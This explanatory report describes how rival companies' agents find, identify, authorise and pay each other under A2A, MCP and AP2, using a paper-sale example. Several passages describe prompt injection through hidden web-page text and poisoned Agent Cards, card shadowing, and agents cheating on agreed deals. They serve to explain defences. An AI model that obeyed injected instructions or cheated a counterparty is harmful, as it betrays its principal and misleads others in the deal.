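# Interaction protocols for autonomous agents built by rival developers

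## Who is on each side when two companies' agents deal with each other?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps and can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Companies have begun to use agents to deal with other companies' agents. For example, one company's agent looks for a supplier, the supplier's agent responds, and the two settle terms. They do this through interaction protocols, which are shared rules for the format and order of messages. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) traces two of these protocols to companies that compete in selling models. Google developed A2A (Agent2Agent), which agents use to find each other and assign tasks, and Anthropic developed MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects an agent to tools and data.

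When a company's own agents fail to work together, its engineers can read the logs, rewrite the instructions or replace the model. They can't do any of that to the agent on the other side of a deal. There are usually several companies behind that agent, and the engineers see only its messages and whatever documents those companies choose to share.

### The parties behind an agent

Each agent involves four parties. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A second party runs the agent by hosting it and giving it accounts and permissions. A third builds the agent by writing the software around the model. The fourth is the lab, the company that trained the model. In an exchange, each side's counterparty is the other agent together with its principal.

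One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model under ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and hosts it, so only the principal is a separate party. The roles are more divided for the Breeze agents of HubSpot, a maker of business software. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, HubSpot supplies the platform and templates, OpenAI supplies the model, and a business customer fills in the templates and sets the agent running. The customer cannot inspect the model and may use the agent in ways HubSpot did not foresee.

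*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how such an agent's decisions are split between the lab's model and the builder's software, or wrapper. The wrapper sends the model a plain-language statement of the agent's purpose, followed by the user's request. The model returns text and proposed uses of tools. The wrapper approves the proposals, activates the tools, collects the results and repeats the cycle. So the lab's model may propose a payment, but the builder's software makes it. The paper gives the wrapper "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm and gives the user "final responsibility" for using the chain at all, which leaves some room for argument about who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

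Legal writers divide the chain in much the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds three roles in the EU's AI Act: the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) follows the model from its developer through one or more deployers to the user, and concludes that none of them has a complete picture of how the system works. Users know best what they want from the agent but may know nothing of the faults its developer found. If the people on one side don't fully understand their own agent, the counterparty is unlikely to. Neither list gives the principal a separate role, but bargaining requires one because it matters a good deal whose interests the agent serves. For example, a travel site might run a booking agent for its customers while earning commission from hotels.

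It would be natural to suppose that rival companies' agents run on rival models. Often they don't. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only the leading labs themselves and some Chinese developers ran their own. If agents were spread evenly over three families, one chance pairing in three would have the same family on both sides. (The survey describes the market on 31 December 2025 and leaves out small and specialised products, so the true share could be quite different.)

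The reverse also happens, since nine of the 30 let the customer choose among different labs' models. Microsoft's Researcher agent works with either GPT or Claude, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. When Microsoft added Claude to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in 2025, it kept OpenAI's models as the default for new agents. If an administrator disabled the Anthropic models, the system automatically fell back to OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic models join Microsoft Copilot Studio for enhanced AI flexibility*. An agent could therefore keep its name and job while its model changed, and whatever a supplier had learned about its behavior over a year of orders would apply to the old model.

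Outsiders may not be able to find out which model they face, even in one of the industry's most closely watched products. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Apple's new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Two months later, *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI* (Kitson, 2026) reported Apple's position that Siri uses Apple's own models and has no Gemini software embedded in it. Both accounts describe the two companies as working together, but they differ on whose model answers the user.

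### A sale with limits of 100 and 60

Suppose a print shop wants a case of paper and a wholesaler has one to sell. The shop's agent is allowed to pay up to 100, and the wholesaler's agent can accept as little as 60. The agents run on models from different labs, and neither knows the other's limit.

Economists call the worst price a party would still accept its reservation price. If the seller's is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the gap of 40 is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. A deal at 85 gives the seller 25 and the buyer 15, while a deal at 80 would give them 20 each. Any price strictly between the limits leaves both better off than no deal, but within that range every unit one side gains comes from the other. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its limit. If the seller's agent learns that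 the buyer would go to 100, it can hold out for 99 and leave the buyer a gain of 1.

Now a message reaches the buyer's agent, offering the paper at 85. The buyer has four different things to worry about:

- Do the two agents mean the same thing by it? Perhaps the seller's 85 excludes delivery.
- Who is speaking? The message may not come from the wholesaler at all.
- What may the speaker do? A genuine agent of the wholesaler may have permission to quote prices but not to sell.
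- How will it behave from here on, if the buyer offers 70, say, or returns a damaged case?

People confuse these questions, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others. For example, a buyer's agent that accepts a price of 99 can understand the offer, deal with the right company and stay within its limit, but still give the seller 39 of the 40 in surplus they were bargaining over.

### Shared meaning, from the Contract Net to language models

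In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) had computers in a network share out work by tender. A machine with a task announced who could bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closed. Idle machines ranked the announcements and bid, and the first machine awarded the contract. In Smith's example, processors mapping road traffic recruited sensors this way. The machines used a simple common language and belonged to one system working on one problem, so no machine stood to gain from an exaggerated bid. The agent communication languages of the 1990s were meant for more varied groups of agents. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) marked each message with the kind of speech act it performed, such as a question or an assertion. A query about IBM's share price also named the language it was written in and its ontology, the vocabulary that defined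 its terms, which both agents had to share already. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, developed a similar language and made its message structure a standard (FIPA, 2002), but it never caught on across the open web. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) blame its complexity and its poor fit with the web's simple, self-contained requests. They add that in trials even agents that followed the standard needed side agreements before they could work together.

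Language models changed this because they read and write ordinary language. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) notes that agents now depend less on a rigid vocabulary agreed in advance than they did with the earlier languages. The print shop's agent can ask for "white, 80 gram, by Thursday" even if no committee has defined paper weights. Petrova and colleagues describe this change as meaning moving from the data into the model.

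*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that A2A and MCP standardise the format of a message but not its meaning. The content is in natural language, which the receiving model has to interpret. One model may read "by Thursday" as the deadline for shipping an order and the other as the deadline for delivering it, even though both agents' messages are valid under the protocol.

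Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) revive Smith's tendering in *LLM-X*. They built an exchange in which personal agents issue calls for proposals and answer with offers, while a gateway checks the format of every message. They present their tests, with 5, 9 and 12 bidding agents, as an evaluation of negotiation between language models at scale, but the bidders were Python scripts. They argue that real models would preserve the same message flow, and they may be right. But a script never misreads an order, so the tests show how fast the exchange carries messages, not whether two models would understand each other on it.

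### Identity, authority and behaviour

Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default even that they were AI, let alone whom they acted for. Still, a record can establish an agent's identity and authority. The wholesaler can sign a statement that this agent is its own and may sell paper for 60 or more, and the buyer can check the signature.

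Behaviour is harder to establish because it includes an agent's conditional behaviour, meaning what it would do in each situation it might face. Many of those situations have not arisen yet, and most never will. Suppose the seller's agent opens at 95 and comes down to 85 after two rounds. The buyer still doesn't know what the agent would have done after four rounds, on hearing of a rival quote at 65, or on discovering that the buyer had no other supplier. Even a long history of deals shows only how the agent acted in the situations that came up.

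Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A model receives both its principal's orders and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. The wholesaler's product page, for example, might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling purchasing agents to accept the list price. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found a similar problem in 2025 with Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which could execute malicious content on a web page as commands. An agent can refuse to open a suspicious page, but it can hardly refuse to read the other side's offers, which come from someone with an interest in influencing its decisions.

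The other checks also do not catch an injected instruction. The seller is who it claims to be, the buyer's agent has authority to spend 100, and both understand the price, but the buyer's agent does something its principal never wanted.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Agents can behave badly without any such trick. Suppose the two have agreed on 85. The seller's agent can now send the paper it promised or a cheaper grade, and the buyer's agent can pay in full or invent a complaint and hold some of the money back. Each has to choose before it knows what the other has done. Leave the prices aside and score the results on a new scale, with the seller's payoff first:

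| | Buyer keeps the deal | Buyer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer and seller face a prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer keeps the deal, the seller gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by cheating. If the buyer cheats, the seller gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by cheating. The seller does better by cheating in both cases, and so does the buyer, whose payoffs are the same. So both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by keeping the deal.

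Mutual cheating here is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. When both sides cheat, each gets 1, and a seller that alone switched to honesty would drop to 0. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 3 to 5 by cheating while the other stayed honest. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and experiments are needed to show whether agents running on language models will reach it.

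If the two agents promise each other beforehand to keep the deal, the payoffs in the table do not change. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats messages between agents as signals sent before play, after which each agent decides independently, based on its own payoff and information. The seller would face a different choice if its side could establish that the buyer's agent would keep the deal if the seller's agent did, and cheat if the seller's agent cheated. The seller would then be choosing between a payoff of 3 for keeping the deal and 1 for cheating.

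## How do two companies' agents find each other and exchange work?

Suppose the print shop and the paper wholesaler both use A2A. The shop's agent downloads a short file that describes the wholesaler's agent, logs in and sends a message. The wholesaler's agent opens a numbered task, and the two exchange messages until the task ends. In A2A's terms, the shop's agent is the client because it requests the work, and the wholesaler's agent is the server, or remote agent, because it does the work.

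### The Agent Card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives a company three ways to distribute its Agent Card file. The company can put the card at a fixed place on its own website (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), list it in a registry of agents, or have business partners enter its address by hand.

The fixed place only helps a buyer that already knows the wholesaler's website. To search for paper suppliers, the shop's agent needs a registry, but Rijo notes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) that A2A has no standard way to query one. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing site Hugging Face launched a separate protocol for finding services, Agentic Resource Discovery. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find. A competitor that runs the registry could therefore make the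 wholesaler harder to find.

Here is an invented card for the wholesaler, with the web addresses shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "Paper Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for office paper.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Paper Wholesale",
    "url": "wholesaler.example"
  },
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "wholesaler.example/a2a",
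      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "tradeKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "Trade-Key" }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote-paper",
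      "name": "Quote for paper",
      "description": "Gives a price and date for a stated quantity.",
      "tags": ["paper", "quotes"],
      "examples": ["One case of white 80 gram A4 by Thursday"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field lists the addresses that accept messages, with the format and A2A version each one uses. The list is in order of preference, and the client uses the first entry it can handle. The `capabilities` field shows which optional features the agent supports. This agent can notify a client when something changes, but it can't stream updates over an open connection. The `securitySchemes` field specifies how the client logs in, in this case with an access key.

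The `skills` field lists what the agent offers. Another company's agent may read it when deciding whether to send work, so Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls the field's example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". The agent reading them should probably treat them as advertising.

The card has a field for only one of the four parties behind an agent, the company that provides the service. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to A2A's data types, lists every field on the card, and none is for the principal, the lab or the underlying model. The wholesaler could name its model in the free-text description but doesn't have to. The card also carries a version number for the agent, but the wholesaler sets that number and could switch models without changing it.

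The wholesaler can also sign the card and offer a fuller one to clients that have logged in. The fuller card may list extra skills and differ from client to client. For example, the wholesaler could show its regular customers a skill for buying on credit and leave it off the shop's card, and the shop would have no way of knowing.

### Messages, tasks and the two pauses

The shop's agent now sends its first message:

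```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "shop-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please supply one case of white 80 gram A4 by Thursday. What is your price?" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Every message from client to server is labeled `ROLE_USER`, even when the client is another company's agent. Replies are labeled `ROLE_AGENT`. Each message contains one or more parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

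The wholesaler's agent can answer with a single message, such as a price. For longer work, it opens a task. Each task has an ID assigned by the server, a current state, a history of messages and, eventually, results. A separate context ID groups related tasks, such as a quote and the order that follows it.

A task can be in one of eight states (the protocol also has a ninth value, "unspecified", for a state nobody has set):

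| State | What it might mean for the paper |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The wholesaler's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | The agent is checking stock |
| Input required | The agent asks whether Thursday is the shipping date or the delivery date |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs approval to charge the shop's trade account |
| Completed | The agent has finished the job successfully |
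| Failed | The stock system broke down and the job ended in an error |
| Cancelled | The shop called the job off in time |
| Rejected | The agent declined the job |

Two of these states pause the task. One is "input required", which the wholesaler's agent sets when it needs more information and sends a question. The shop's agent answers in a new message with the same task ID, and work resumes. In the specification's own example, a client asks for a flight and the agent asks where it should leave from and where it should go. The two agents can use this pause to clarify what "by Thursday" means, but only if one of them notices that it's unclear.

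The other pause is for permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops for authorisation before it restarts a live payments service. The client can give permission, find a person who can, or refuse. If the client is working for someone else, as when the print shop's agent buys paper for a customer's order, it can pause the customer's task and pass the request up. A request could go through several companies before it reaches someone who can approve it.

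A credential, such as a password or access token, should not come back down that chain, because every agent on the way could read it. The specification recommends sending it straight to the agent that asked for it, over a separate secure channel. The drawback is that the wholesaler's agent can resume work without the shop's agent knowing.

The shop's agent can follow the task by asking for its state at intervals, keeping a connection open for updates, or registering an address for notifications. If it does none of these, its original request waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers that a sensible default for a five-second answer but a bad one for twenty minutes of research, because the connection may time out.

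The agent doing the work returns its results as artifacts, which are made of the same kinds of parts as messages. For the shop, the artifact might be an order confirmation, either as a document or as data its accounting software can read. Once a task has been completed, cancelled or rejected, or has failed, it accepts no further messages. If the paper arrives damaged, the shop's agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one.

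The server controls all the states, so the wholesaler's agent decides when the job counts as completed. A2A has no "disputed" state for a shop that disagrees. The shop can ask to cancel, but the attempt may fail. This is reasonable when one agent hands work to another and can use a different agent if the work is bad. It suits a sale less well, because both sides have obligations but only the seller's agent keeps the official record of the job's status.

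### Opaque execution

While the task is "working", the wholesaler's agent might look up stock, ask a second model for pricing advice, or compare the shop with its other customers. The shop's agent sees none of this. Under A2A's principle of opaque execution, agents work together based on what they declare and send, and neither has to share its reasoning, plans or tools. Ghumare also lists the other agent's memory and model among the things a client doesn't get. The client gets a card, a task ID, the states the task passes through, and whatever else the other agent decides to send.

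Competitors want this opacity because it keeps sensitive information private. The wholesaler's limit of 60 is probably written in its agent's instructions, perhaps next to its costs and the discounts it gives other customers. Opacity also lets a company integrate an agent it doesn't control, according to *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*. The shop's engineers don't need to know how the wholesaler's agent works, and the wholesaler can rebuild it without breaking the connection.

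The specification also protects customers from each other. A server must not reveal that a task exists to a client not authorized to see it, and it should return the same response whether the task belongs to someone else or never existed. This prevents a rival print shop from trying task numbers to learn who has been buying paper.

None of this stops an agent from giving its secrets away. If the wholesaler's agent writes "I can't go below 60", that is a valid A2A message. Opacity also protects dishonest sellers. The buyer can't tell from outside whether an agent has already decided to send a cheaper grade of paper, and A2A has no request the buyer could use to ask for evidence.

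### How A2A differs from MCP

Companies often use A2A and MCP together. The shop's agent sends its request over A2A, and the wholesaler's agent then uses MCP to query its own stock database. The A2A project calls MCP the "vertical" layer and A2A the "horizontal" one in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

Giving work to a remote agent differs from calling a tool largely because the caller knows less about what will happen. A tool normally comes with a description of its inputs and outputs, and it returns an answer when the agent calls it. A remote agent can ask questions, take a day to finish the job, or decline it.

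Deals between companies' agents won't necessarily run over A2A, the protocol designed for agents, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can now handle some of the same exchanges. MCP's July 2026 specification added an extension for long-running tasks, according to Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)*. With this extension, a call to a tool can return a task to follow up later. MCP also has a type of result for requesting more input. A wholesaler could therefore present its sales agent as a tool called "get a quote" and never use A2A. Something similar already happens in advertising. Rijo reports that the sample agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries.

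Two other projects cover parts of the problem that A2A treats lightly. AGNTCY deals with how agents find and identify each other. It began at Cisco and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. AGNTCY can work alongside A2A through extensions, optional additions that an agent declares on its card. The Agent Network Protocol aims to create an open network with no central platform. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner controls with a cryptographic key, and two agents can first negotiate which protocol to use. Branscombe lists several more projects and quotes a Forrester analyst, David Mooter, who calls the situation a "land grab".

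### A2A has no standard offer or acceptance

In the earlier price negotiation, the wholesaler's agent sends "We can do 85" and sets the task to "input required". The shop's agent replies "Sounds good". Have they made a deal?

A2A can't settle it. A message has fields for its ID, sender's role, parts, task, context and any extra data, but none that marks it as an offer, a counteroffer or an acceptance. Nothing shows how long the price of 85 stands, whether it includes delivery, or whether "Sounds good" commits the shop to pay. The wholesaler's agent might mark the task completed at this point, which could mean that it has a binding order or only that it has finished giving a quote.

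The agents could put the price in a structured part, for example as `"price": 85`. A program can read that more reliably than a sentence, but the two companies still have to agree on what `price` covers. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* gives the example of a "book_flight" task to "New York", which two agents can parse the same way but interpret differently.

A2A gives "completed" and "rejected" a shared meaning as states of a task, but it does nothing similar for the terms of a bargain. The three layers of its specification are a data model, a set of operations and the formats for sending them. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) instead describes the layers as communication, syntax and semantics, with the last supplying shared understanding. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), also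 credits A2A with "a common semantic model". In the same announcement, Luca Muscariello of Cisco more accurately calls it "the syntactic layer" and sees richer semantics as something still to build.

Older agent languages did have a vocabulary for negotiation. The FIPA language had a message type for proposing, and Petrova and colleagues note that it defined its message types in formal logic. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is a closer comparison because it later merged into A2A. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), IBM's protocol had message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. The paper isn't wholly reliable on history, since it dates Google's donation of A2A a year late, but if it's right about IBM's protocol, the merged standard did not keep those types. The same paper describes A2A as built around delegating tasks to agents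 that can handle them, which may explain why it lacks message types for negotiation.

Companies can add the missing words themselves. A group of paper sellers could write an extension that defines an offer, and each seller could mark it as required on its card. An agent that didn't support the extension would then get an error. But the extension only helps if both sides have adopted it, so companies would again need side agreements, as FIPA's users did. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* counts four official example extensions: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. From their names, none appears to be about offers.

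A2A also doesn't require agents to detect repeated messages. Suppose the connection drops just after the shop's agent places its order, and the agent sends the order again. The wholesaler's agent may use the message ID to recognise the duplicate, but if it doesn't, the shop could end up with two cases of paper.

### Typed negotiation in LLM-X

LLM-X, the exchange that Lorenzoni and colleagues built on Smith's tendering, provides one possible vocabulary for bargaining, with five types of message: a call for proposals, an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, and an acknowledgement that a message has arrived. An offer contains a value, a time and any conditions. An acceptance or rejection includes the ID of the message it answers.

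In the print shop's case, "Sounds good" would become an acceptance of one particular offer. LLM-X also supports alternating offers, in which two agents trade counterproposals until they agree or stop. Each counterproposal has fields for its terms, how long it stays valid and what would count as accepting it. If an offer expired at noon, an acceptance at one o'clock would clearly be too late.

The tests give less support than the design does. Lorenzoni and colleagues compared a strict, a middle and a lenient policy for the agent that issues the call, and only the middle one produced confirmations, three in each test. Under the strict policy, the agent waited for every offer before deciding. In two-minute tests of that policy with 5, 9 and 12 bidders, the bidders sent 15, 27 and 36 offers, but the logs show no acceptances or rejections. Rounds under the lenient policy also ended without an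 explicit acceptance.

In LLM-X's longest run, which lasted 12 hours, the exchange issued 1,612 calls and received 9,672 offers. The paper reports 806 valid rounds and describes them as 100% complete. Since 9,672 is exactly 12 offers for each of 806 rounds, the other 806 calls seem to have drawn no offers. "Complete" means that the offers arrived, not that anyone made a deal. LLM-X outlines well the messages that A2A lacks, but its tests barely used the messages that close a sale.

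### From Google to a shared foundation

Google announced A2A with more than 50 partner companies on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP.

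Shared ownership of a protocol matters when its users are rivals, because a company that built its sales agent on a competitor's protocol would depend on that competitor's plans and release dates. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) acknowledges that A2A's partners "include direct competitors" and argues that such a group stays together only if no member controls the standard. The foundation has an interest in making this argument, but it is sensible. The foundation doesn't cover everything agents need for a sale, however. Metavert notes that two commerce protocols, AP2 and the Universal Commerce Protocol, remain outside it.

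The early versions changed quickly. Ghumare writes that nearly every field-level detail in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong. For example, the card's file name changed in July 2025, and version 1.0 replaced the card's single address with a list. An agent that sends no version number counts as using version 0.3, so it gets an error if it contacts an agent that accepts only 1.0.

Many live services still use the older version of A2A. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* states that its service implements version 0.3, and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes a 0.3 card. Two companies can therefore both support A2A and still find that their agents can't communicate because they use different versions. The newer agent can solve this by offering both. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

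### How many companies use it?

The usual figure for A2A's backing comes from the Linux Foundation, which announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations were "supporting the standard". The Agentic AI Foundation repeated the number in August. An organisation can back a standard without running any agents on it, however, and the figure doesn't measure how many tasks pass between companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also built support for A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it available to their customers but doesn't show how many have adopted it.

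The picture caption at the top of Rijo's November 2026 article suggests much weaker adoption, saying "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". Unlike the 150, this figure counts use and comes with a total. But 22 is a small group, and the 23% share depends heavily on which firms are included and on what counts as use, which could mean running a public A2A agent or only selling software that can connect to one. The two numbers are compatible, since a standard can have 150 supporters while most of a given set of AI firms don't use it. Neither is an estimate of how common A2A is across the economy.

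Named deployments are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and several Android phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. These are real exchanges between separate companies' agents and could reach a very large number of phones, but they are simple hand-offs on behalf of a single user. The assistant and WeChat aren't negotiating a price, so their success is little evidence of how well A2A would work for the print shop and the wholesaler.

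In December 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion announced Interoperable Context, a consortium to make agents interoperable. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*, explains that a business's agents build up instructions, skills, documents and working habits, which the business loses when it changes supplier. The founders want businesses to be able to take these with them. They have promised to adopt and extend existing standards where they can, and have invited rivals to join. Google, whose engineers developed A2A, and Anthropic, whose engineers developed MCP, are not among the four founders.

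The founders' open letter limits the plan by accepting that chat histories, memories and personal settings may reasonably stay on one platform to protect privacy, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、微软、OpenAI组建AI智能体联盟，推动跨平台数据互通* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The consortium is also addressing a different problem from A2A's. It would help the print shop move its purchasing agent from one supplier's platform to another without starting again, but it would not help that agent find the wholesaler's agent or exchange work with it.

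## How does an agent prove who it acts for and what it may do?

The print shop's agent has found a card with the wholesaler's name on it, but anyone could have written it. The wholesaler can't be sure who wrote the shop's messages either, and it also needs to know whether the shop's agent may spend money. Both companies can use digital signatures. To sign a document, a company combines it with a secret number, its private key, to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

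### Checking a signed Agent Card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how the shop's agent checks a signed card:

1. It takes a signature from the card's `signatures` field and reads the ID of the key that made it.
2. It gets the public key with that ID, either from a store of keys it already trusts or from a web address supplied with the signature.
3. It rebuilds the text that the wholesaler signed. It removes the `signatures` field and any default values, then puts the other fields in a standard order without extra spaces, because two programs can write the same data differently.
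4. It uses the public key to check the signature against that text.

This prevents shadowing, an attack that Ghumare takes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker copies the wholesaler's card and changes only the address for messages, so the shop's orders go to the attacker. An encrypted connection doesn't help, because the shop's agent would have a secure connection to the wrong company. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, the signature stays with the card when someone stores it or a registry passes it on. A competitor that ran the registry therefore couldn't secretly edit the card.

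Step 2 is the weak point. An impostor can write a card in the wholesaler's name, sign it with its own key and supply the address of its own public key, and the signature will be valid. According to the specification, signatures let clients verify that a card comes from "the claimed provider", but that's true only if the shop already knows which key belongs to the wholesaler, perhaps from an earlier order. Ghumare writes that a signature shows the card hasn't been altered but not who issued it, and that the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

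A valid signature doesn't make the card safe to read, either. In another attack, context poisoning, the card's descriptions or example requests contain a prompt injection. If the wholesaler wrote the injected text itself, the signature will still be valid. Signing is also optional in A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify signatures.

### Logging in

The signed card helps the shop identify the wholesaler. To identify the shop, the wholesaler's server requires a login with every request. Tyk's *A2A security* explains that these credentials travel in the header of the web request, outside the A2A message, and that the client has to obtain them separately beforehand. The main schemes establish different things:

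| Scheme | What the shop's agent presents | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A secret string that the wholesaler issued earlier | The caller has the string for the shop's account |
| OAuth 2.0 | A token from an authorisation server, usually limited to certain operations | That server allowed this software to perform those operations |
| OpenID Connect | An OAuth login plus a signed statement about the user | An identity provider vouches for who logged in |
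| Mutual TLS | A certificate, and proof that the caller holds its private key | The caller controls the key of the organisation or machine that the certificate names |

Anyone who copies the shop's API key can pose as the shop, and the same is true of most OAuth tokens. The private key used in mutual TLS is harder to steal because it never leaves its owner's machine.

A login may identify the wrong party for a sale. Suppose the shop uses a purchasing service that buys for 500 small businesses under a single API key. The wholesaler can tell that the service is calling but not which business will pay. An OAuth token might also permit its holder to "create orders", but it doesn't normally limit the order to one case of paper for at most 100. Under A2A, each server decides what a logged-in client may do.

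### Passing on a limited permission

The shop's owner can delegate authority to her agent by signing a statement that the agent, identified by its public key, may do a particular thing until a certain date. The wholesaler can check her signature and then check that the agent holds the private key that matches its public key. This is safer than giving the agent the company's card number and password, which would let it buy anything she could.

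This gets harder when the shop's agent hires a third agent to look for paper. If it passes on its own token, the new agent gets all of its authority, and the wholesaler can't tell the two apart. The shop's agent could instead ask for approval each time through A2A's "authorisation required" pause. Ghumare notes that pausing doesn't itself grant permission, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. If companies send credentials along a chain of agents, the specification recommends making each credential usable only by the agent that asked for it.

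A third option is a chain of signed permissions, each narrower than the one before. The owner might allow her agent to spend 100, and her agent might allow the searching agent to spend 90. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the protocol's design could support such a chain, but this version doesn't cover delegation between agents. It lets the searching agent put together an order, but the shop's agent has to sign it.

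### AP2's mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for showing that a principal authorised an agent's purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with an "intent mandate" and a "cart mandate" (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*), but those names are now out of date. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets agents pay while the principal is away, and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

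AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own. Ordinary code must do all the checking. The trusted surface, which is the screen where the principal approves a purchase, can't run on a language model either.

Version 0.2 has two types of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and the Payment Mandate covers the money. Each can be open, which means it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which means it applies to one particular purchase. When the principal is away, they work like this:

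| Mandate | Contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable goods and sellers | Principal | Merchant |
| Closed Checkout | One exact order | Agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits such as a maximum price | Principal | Wallet, card network, merchant's payment processor |
| Closed Payment | One exact payment | Agent | Wallet, card network, merchant's payment processor |

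(AP2's term for the wallet is "credential provider".) If the principal is present, she signs the closed mandates herself and doesn't need open ones.

"Principal" in the table covers two arrangements. In one, an issuer that the wholesaler trusts, such as a bank, gives the owner a digital credential, and she signs with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains her consent and signs with its own key. The wholesaler then has only that company's assurance that she agreed, and may not know the company.

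Suppose the owner wants her agent to buy the paper overnight. She approves an open Checkout Mandate for one case of white A4 from any of three sellers, and an open Payment Mandate with a cap of 100. In simplified form, and taking the prices as dollars, the Payment Mandate would look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 10000 },
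    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["(three paper sellers)"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "(fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" }
}
```

The cap is in cents, so 100 dollars is written as 10000. AP2's documentation specifies whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of `100.50`. If one developer writes caps in cents and another reads them as dollars, the limit will be a hundred times too high.

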